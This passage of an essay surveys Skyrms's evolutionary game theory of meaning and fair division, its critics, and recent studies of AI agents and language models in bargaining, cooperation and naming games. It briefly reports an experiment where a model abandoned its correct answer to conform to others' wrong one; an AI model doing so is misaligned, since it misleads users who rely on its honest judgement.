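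Barrett and colleagues doubted that the one-shot dilemma was the right problem to study. Early humans lived in small bands, so they would almost never have met a partner only once, and strategies like Tit for Tat can evolve even when players pair at random. The same doubt applies to the ultimatum game, which assumes a proposer with no reputation to maintain. Skyrms's lecture contains a partial answer. Even if Tit for Tat players meet partners at random, their acts of cooperation soon fall mostly on other cooperators, so the evolution of cooperation still depends on correlation. This preserves the general principle but not the claim that our ancestors evolved a strongly dominated strategy, because Tit for Tat isn't dominated in the repeated game.

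### How signals could acquire meaning

People need some language before they can agree on what a word means. The philosopher W. V. Quine used this circularity to question whether meaning could be based on convention. David Lewis replied in 1969 with a game that needs no prior agreement.

In the simplest signaling game, the world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each act is right for a different state. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 if it isn't, so their interests never conflict.

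The two possible codes are A, which pairs signal 1 with state 1 and signal 2 with state 2, and B, which swaps the signals. The act is always right if sender and receiver use the same code, in which case they have a signaling system, and always wrong if they use different codes.

Rational choice allows both codes and a third kind of equilibrium, in which the signals mean nothing. The receiver has no reason to listen if the sender ignores the state, and the sender has no reason to say anything informative if the receiver isn't listening, so neither can gain by changing alone. Skyrms calls these "babbling equilibria".

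Lewis used common knowledge to explain why a code lasts. He used salience, a feature that makes one option stand out, to explain how people settle on the code in the first place. His example was a scarecrow sunk to its chest in quicksand as a warning to travellers. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, repeats Skyrms's question of where the common knowledge comes from. He adds that the scarecrow can warn travellers only if they see it as standing for a person, which already involves meaning.

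Skyrms's evolutionary model has no such requirement. Players are senders half the time and receivers the other half. One type sends and reads by code A. The other two are muddled: one sends by A and reads by B, and the other sends by B and reads by A. These are the average payoffs to the row player:

| | Sends A, reads A | Sends A, reads B | Sends B, reads A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends A, reads A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
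| Sends A, reads B | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends B, reads A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Muddled players always understand players of the opposite muddled type but never those of their own type. If consistent players make up a share s of the population, their average payoff is 1/2 + s/2. Muddled players together average at most 1/2, which they reach only when their two types are equally common. With 10 percent consistent players and 45 percent of each muddled type, consistent players average 0.55 and muddled players 0.50. Consistent players gain a larger advantage as they spread, and they take over from any starting point that contains some of them. As with correlated bargaining, Skyrms's proof from 2000 does not depend on the exact form of the replicator dynamics.

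If some players also use code B consistently, the population settles on one code or the other, depending on the initial mix of strategies. What each signal means is then an accident of history, as one would expect of a convention.

### From moral certainty to "I was wrong"

Skyrms was much more confident about this result than about fair division. In 1996 he wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", using an old term for a probability so close to certainty that nobody could perceive the difference. He quoted that sentence in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his 2010 book *Signals*, and retracted it nine pages later with the words "I was wrong." In the second edition of *Evolution of the Social Contract*, he still holds that meaning can arise spontaneously, but writes that this is "guaranteed to happen only in some circumstances".

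Huttegger proved that in the simplest signaling game, with two equally likely states and all sixteen strategies present, the replicator dynamics takes almost every starting population to a signaling system. Babbling is unstable because babblers get a payoff of only 1/2, while a few newcomers with a shared code get the same 1/2 from the babblers and 1 from each other.

That reasoning fails when one state is more common. Suppose state 1 occurs 90 percent of the time and receivers ignore the signals and always choose act 1, so they are right 90 percent of the time. Half the senders always send signal 1 and the other half signal 2. A new receiver who acts on the signals will choose at random and be right only half the time, so newcomers with a code cannot spread. Huttegger proved that whenever two states are unequally likely, a sizeable set of starting populations never reaches a signaling system.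 This set grows as the odds become more unequal, though the benefit of communicating shrinks.

Mutation can make it possible again for signals to acquire meaning. Skyrms reports a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Huttegger in which senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate. Babbling is then unstable as long as the likelier state has a probability below about 0.78. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, babbling is unstable whatever the probabilities. Correlation also helps, but it may need to be high. When one state occurs 80% of the time and the other 20%, e has to reach about 0.45. Rare states can also matter more than their frequency suggests. Predators may seldom appear, for example, but an animal that ignores the alarm when one does can come to serious harm.

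With three or more states, populations can get stuck even when all the states are equally likely. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) describes a population in which senders use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2. For state 3, some send signal 2 and others send signal 3, and receivers respond to both signals with act 3. When receivers get signal 1, some choose act 1 and others choose act 2. Receivers therefore always choose correctly in state 3 but only half the time across states 1 and 2, so players succeed in 2/3 of their games.

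State 3 has two signals and needs only one, so communication would improve if everyone used signal 2 for state 2 instead. But while both signals are in use for state 3, a newcomer who uses signal 2 for state 2 will be misunderstood, because everyone else takes it to mean state 3. The newcomer does worse than the residents, so the population stays where it is. In simulations, about 4.7 percent of random starting points led to partial communication of this sort, and the rest led to a signaling system.

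This trap is easy to escape because the two signals for state 3 work equally well. Selection therefore doesn't preserve the mixture, and chance can eventually eliminate one of the signals. Newcomers can then adopt the unused signal without being misunderstood. In the simulations Skyrms reported, with mutation rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, every run ended close to a signaling system, although nobody had yet fully analyzed the three-state game with mutation mathematically.

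## What the models show about human justice and about AI agents

On Lewis's account, people who send and read a signal consistently have given it a meaning, but it is less clear that people who all claim half the cake have a sense of justice. Skyrms wrote only that his cake model might be "a beginning of an explanation" of where our concept of justice comes from, and his critics asked what it had begun to explain.

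### Behaviour without blame

A Greedy newcomer gets nothing in a population where everyone is Fair. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, pointed out that real people would also resent the newcomer. They distinguish someone who tries to take more than a fair share from someone whose interests merely conflict with theirs, and the model doesn't account for this distinction. Kitcher thought it important that natural selection can produce and maintain behaviour that fits our sense of justice, but he also wanted an explanation of the concepts and principles people use to judge that behaviour.

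Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, traces how this objection developed. In 2000 Justin D'Arms, one of the critics of correlated pairing, argued that the models make guilt look pointless. If people stop claiming more than half because they lose by it, then "recognition of the lost returns should suffice". Alexander, who had built the bargaining grid with Skyrms, raised a more general doubt in a 2007 book. He thought such models could show why people come to act as if they were punishing wrongdoers, but he wanted "an account of why people really punish". Volkov illustrates the worry by imagining people who every morning recite rules such as "punish anyone who doesn't share evenly", and who follow them only because they benefit from doing so. The models would fit these people as well as they fit us.

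D'Arms's conclusion goes a little too far. Selection may favour people who claim half, while guilt makes them do it. But a model that contains only claims and payoffs can't explain why people developed guilt rather than a better ability to calculate payoffs.

### Half is not always fair

Barrett and colleagues had doubts about the behaviour too. Skyrms treats the sense of justice as a disposition to act in certain ways. If that disposition evolved in all of us, everyone is inclined to be just, and Barrett and colleagues weren't prepared to assume that. They also doubted that claiming half captures what people mean by justice. Many people would give more to someone who would benefit more from the good, or who had done more to produce it. Utilitarians, followers of Rawls and libertarians build rival theories on such intuitions, and none of those theories always requires equal shares.

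Skyrms can partly answer this, because he stipulates that neither person has any special claim to the cake. But then the model covers only the case where nothing relevant distinguishes the two people, and it doesn't explain why need and effort are reasons to divide things unequally.

Barrett and colleagues also suggested that people might claim half for a reason unrelated to ethics. A player may think that the other person is just like them and so will make the same claim. Half is then the best claim, since it is the largest that both can make successfully. This player confuses correlation with cause, because neither claim influences the other, but the reasoning still leads to equal division.

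### Did our ancestors play this game?

Selection can explain a species' sex ratio because its ancestors faced the problem of how many sons and daughters to have. Barrett and colleagues accepted that early humans had to divide resources. They found it much less plausible that early humans had to make their claims simultaneously and lost everything if the claims added up to more than there was to divide.

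Kitcher considered this the more serious problem. When two of our ancestors came across a fruit tree, one of them was usually strong or fast enough to take what it wanted. He also wondered why anyone would take on the burden of policing others, and why a referee with the power to confiscate the cake would settle for the leftovers. Bargaining could begin only after our ancestors had largely stopped settling such conflicts by force, and Kitcher wanted to know how that had happened.

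He sketched an alternative based on chimpanzees and bonobos. N animals live in a region with r resources, and each can visit k of them before they renew. If Nk is greater than r, there isn't enough for everyone, and the strongest animals take nearly all of it. Two weaker animals can join forces against a third if together they are stronger than it is. The loser then looks for an ally, so coalitions multiply and grow. An animal's success depends on who will take its side, and onlookers remember how it has behaved. A weak animal may therefore do best by accepting poor offers, because others prefer undemanding partners. This is the reverse of the ultimatum models in which a reputation for refusing low offers brings better ones.

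Kitcher didn't work out the dynamics and doubted that anyone could do so neatly. Skyrms had already acknowledged the gap near the end of his book, where he said "I would have written a longer book" if he had known of a good account of how coalitions form.

In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defended the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural imitation. He argued that the Nash demand game applies widely to exchanges between people and matters at least as much for the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also pointed to evidence that evolutionary models explain observed behaviour better than rational choice models.

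These points help with the problem of the missing past. If people copy successful claims, fair division could have evolved in villages and markets, long after our ancestors began to bargain. The model also doesn't need a referee, because any deal that collapses when both sides demand too much has the same structure. Kitcher's question about force then concerns an earlier stage of history. But none of this explains resentment or guilt, and improving on rational choice theory is easier than improving on a rival evolutionary account like Kitcher's.

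### Putting motives into the models

Two papers from 2026, both of which cite Skyrms, try to supply what the critics found missing. In Torsell's model of evolving preferences, a fair-minded player values an outcome at

own share − α × (gap between the two shares).

The number α measures how much a player dislikes inequality, and it is zero for selfish players. Fair-minded players dislike inequality even when they are ahead. In each of fifty rounds, two partners divide ten units, each claiming 2.5, 5 or 7.5. They begin with random expectations about each other's claims and adjust them after every round to fit what the partner claimed. Each player always makes the claim with the best expected result by their own standards. This way of learning is called fictitious play.

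The table shows the average total that each type earned when α was 0.25. Splitting equally every time would bring 250.

| | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player earns | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player earns | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more with either kind of partner partly because they reach agreement faster. Two fair-minded players settle on a division after about 2.8 rounds on average, while two selfish players need about 6.1 and waste more before they settle. The other reason is that fair-minded players sometimes get the larger share from selfish partners. When a fair-minded player meets a selfish one, nine pairs out of ten settle on equal shares, but in most of the rest the fair-minded player gets more. Someone who dislikes inequality will claim 2.5 only if almost certain that the partner will claim 7.5, so the selfish player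 is more likely to give way.

Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players, and the fair-minded type took over in 990 of them. It started with 20 players or fewer in 87 populations and still took over in 77 of those.

This partly answers D'Arms. Players who dislike unequal outcomes earn more here than players who care only about their own returns, so the dislike isn't pointless. But it is only a preference about shares and doesn't include blame. Torsell doesn't use the model to predict how common such preferences are, because the model has only two types of player and one game, and fair-mindedness might reduce players' earnings in other games. The advantage also nearly disappears when the unequal claims are four and six. Fair-minded players then earn 223 with each other, and players in every other pairing earn 222.

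Volkov responds to Alexander's objection that no model of this kind can contain real moral motives. He starts from the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. He defines an emotion by its function, which is to make a certain kind of action more likely when something triggers it. On this view, people punish because anger moves them to.

To show that a model can include this, Volkov puts 200 agents on a network, where they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Some agents are capable of anger. When a neighbour defects, they suffer an extra loss and may punish the defector. In one version, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the defector's by 2, but gives the punisher satisfaction worth 2. Agents copy successful strategies and, less often, switch between the angry and calm types. Volkov ran each version 100 times for 10,000 rounds. One version produced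 stable mixtures of angry and calm cooperators. Another produced populations of anger-prone agents, some cooperating and others defecting. He counts the second outcome as fully moral despite the defectors, because he thinks morality lies in the motive, not the act.

Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger and offers it only as a proof of concept. He grants that it omits what anger feels like, and he leaves the question of what games our ancestors played to later work. In the model, the satisfaction of punishing outweighs the loss from doing it, and that satisfaction appears to count towards the success that makes the angry type spread. If so, anger's advantage is partly an assumption of the model. Torsell's model avoids this problem because it counts only material winnings.

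### AI agents with different ideas of fairness

AI researchers study many of the same games, but few seem to use Skyrms's book directly. Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) proposes an "algorithmic social contract", but a society would work this contract out deliberately to govern its algorithms. The paper cites David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which belongs to the tradition of asking what rational people would accept.

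Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, don't cite Skyrms either, but they studied games that have no equivalent of half the cake, where a reasonable person could defend any of several outcomes. In one of these games, two players get something only if they choose the same option. Option B gives one player 4 and the other 1, while option S gives each player 2. B has the larger total, and S is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin between B and S would give the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best by a third standard, the product of the two average payoffs.

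Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. They then matched agents from different pairs, much as agents from different companies might meet. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they had learned different ones. In a more complicated game, some agents treated a partner's different standard as defection and punished it.

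The researchers then built agents that could switch standards when they detected that a partner was following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable standard in common. But an agent that accepts either standard follows whichever one its partner insists on, so the partner benefits from being stubborn. The flexible agent is in much the same position as a Modest player facing a Greedy one.

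### Language models in the same games

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they play any game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

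The 38 games included the Nash demand game, in which Anthropic's models claimed between 32 and 41 percent of the cake, closer to Modest than to Fair. Two such models would leave at least 18 percent unclaimed. Models that cooperated more in other games did not generally claim less in this one. The strongest models played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual figures are rough. The results also may not hold for newer models, since cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models.

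Experiments with whole populations come closer to Skyrms's method. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a model decide, over twelve rounds, how much to give one another. Each copy writes a one-sentence strategy and follows it. The better-scoring half survive, and newcomers read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. Both models played by the same rules, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference.

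Anagnou and Salge also discuss a naming game by Ashery and colleagues in which, as in the signaling game, any shared convention will do. In each round, 24 agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember only their last five encounters. Populations reliably settled on a single name, but the name varied between runs, so the convention was partly an accident of history, as in Skyrms's model. Some names won unusually often, even though individual agents showed no such bias.

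Flint and colleagues followed this up with pairs of competing words and much larger populations, which they simulated using choice probabilities measured from the models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In some cases the other word would also have been stable once established, but populations never reached it because their usual starting point was, in Skyrms's terms, in the winning word's basin of attraction.

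Neither Affonso nor Anagnou and Salge cite Skyrms. The resemblance seems to come from drawing on the same games and earlier work. For example, Anagnou and Salge cite Peyton Young on conventions, as do Stastny and colleagues.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) also revive the objection that behaviour is not enough in *Behavior is Not Enough*, since agents may cooperate because they share a norm, because it pays or because they imitate each other. They ran twelve agents in groups of four for twenty rounds. Each agent could put up to ten units into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 units for each unit put in. After every round, they privately asked each agent what people typically contribute and what they ought to contribute.

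Agents came to agree more closely about what was typical than about what was right. The questions also changed their behaviour, because agents saw their earlier answers when deciding what to give. Average contributions rose by 0.58 to 1.39 units, depending on which of four fairly small models the researchers used. In some versions agents rated one another, and those with good ratings were more likely to be grouped together, which is similar to Skyrms's correlated pairing. This did little to make low contributors give more, and discussion within the group had a much larger effect. Because successful agents didn't reproduce, the experiment didn't test Skyrms's mechanism.

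### What training adds to the payoffs

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agents a goal, often expressed in points. Anagnou and Salge argue that the results therefore largely follow from the payoffs, and that we learn little from them about what the models would otherwise care about. Outside the laboratory there may be no score. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may be told to "get a good deal" but also tend, because of its training, to help the seller's agent. If many such agents deal with each other, we can't predict their norms from a payoff table.

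They illustrate this with an experiment by Zhu and colleagues on conformity. A model that had answered a question correctly on its own saw a list of other participants who had all given the same wrong answer, and in many cases it switched to theirs. People conform partly because others can approve or disapprove of them. The model had picked up this human habit even though the other participants were only lines of text that could do neither.

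Fair division may be a habit of the same kind. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues that traced fairness in language models' bargaining to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If a population of language models all claimed half the cake, this would not be good evidence for Skyrms's explanation, because the models could have learned from human writing that half is fair. Their training text could even have included descriptions of the game. In Skyrms's model, the payoffs and the starting mixture of strategies determine the outcome, whereas training a language model shapes both the starting mixture and how agents respond to success.

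Anagnou and Salge suggest ways to separate these influences. Researchers could compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and compare games that state the payoffs with games that leave the model to judge what matters. They could then remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the norm survives. If the agents still claimed half, and had never needed such pressure to do so, they would be repeating a human norm rather than maintaining one of their own.
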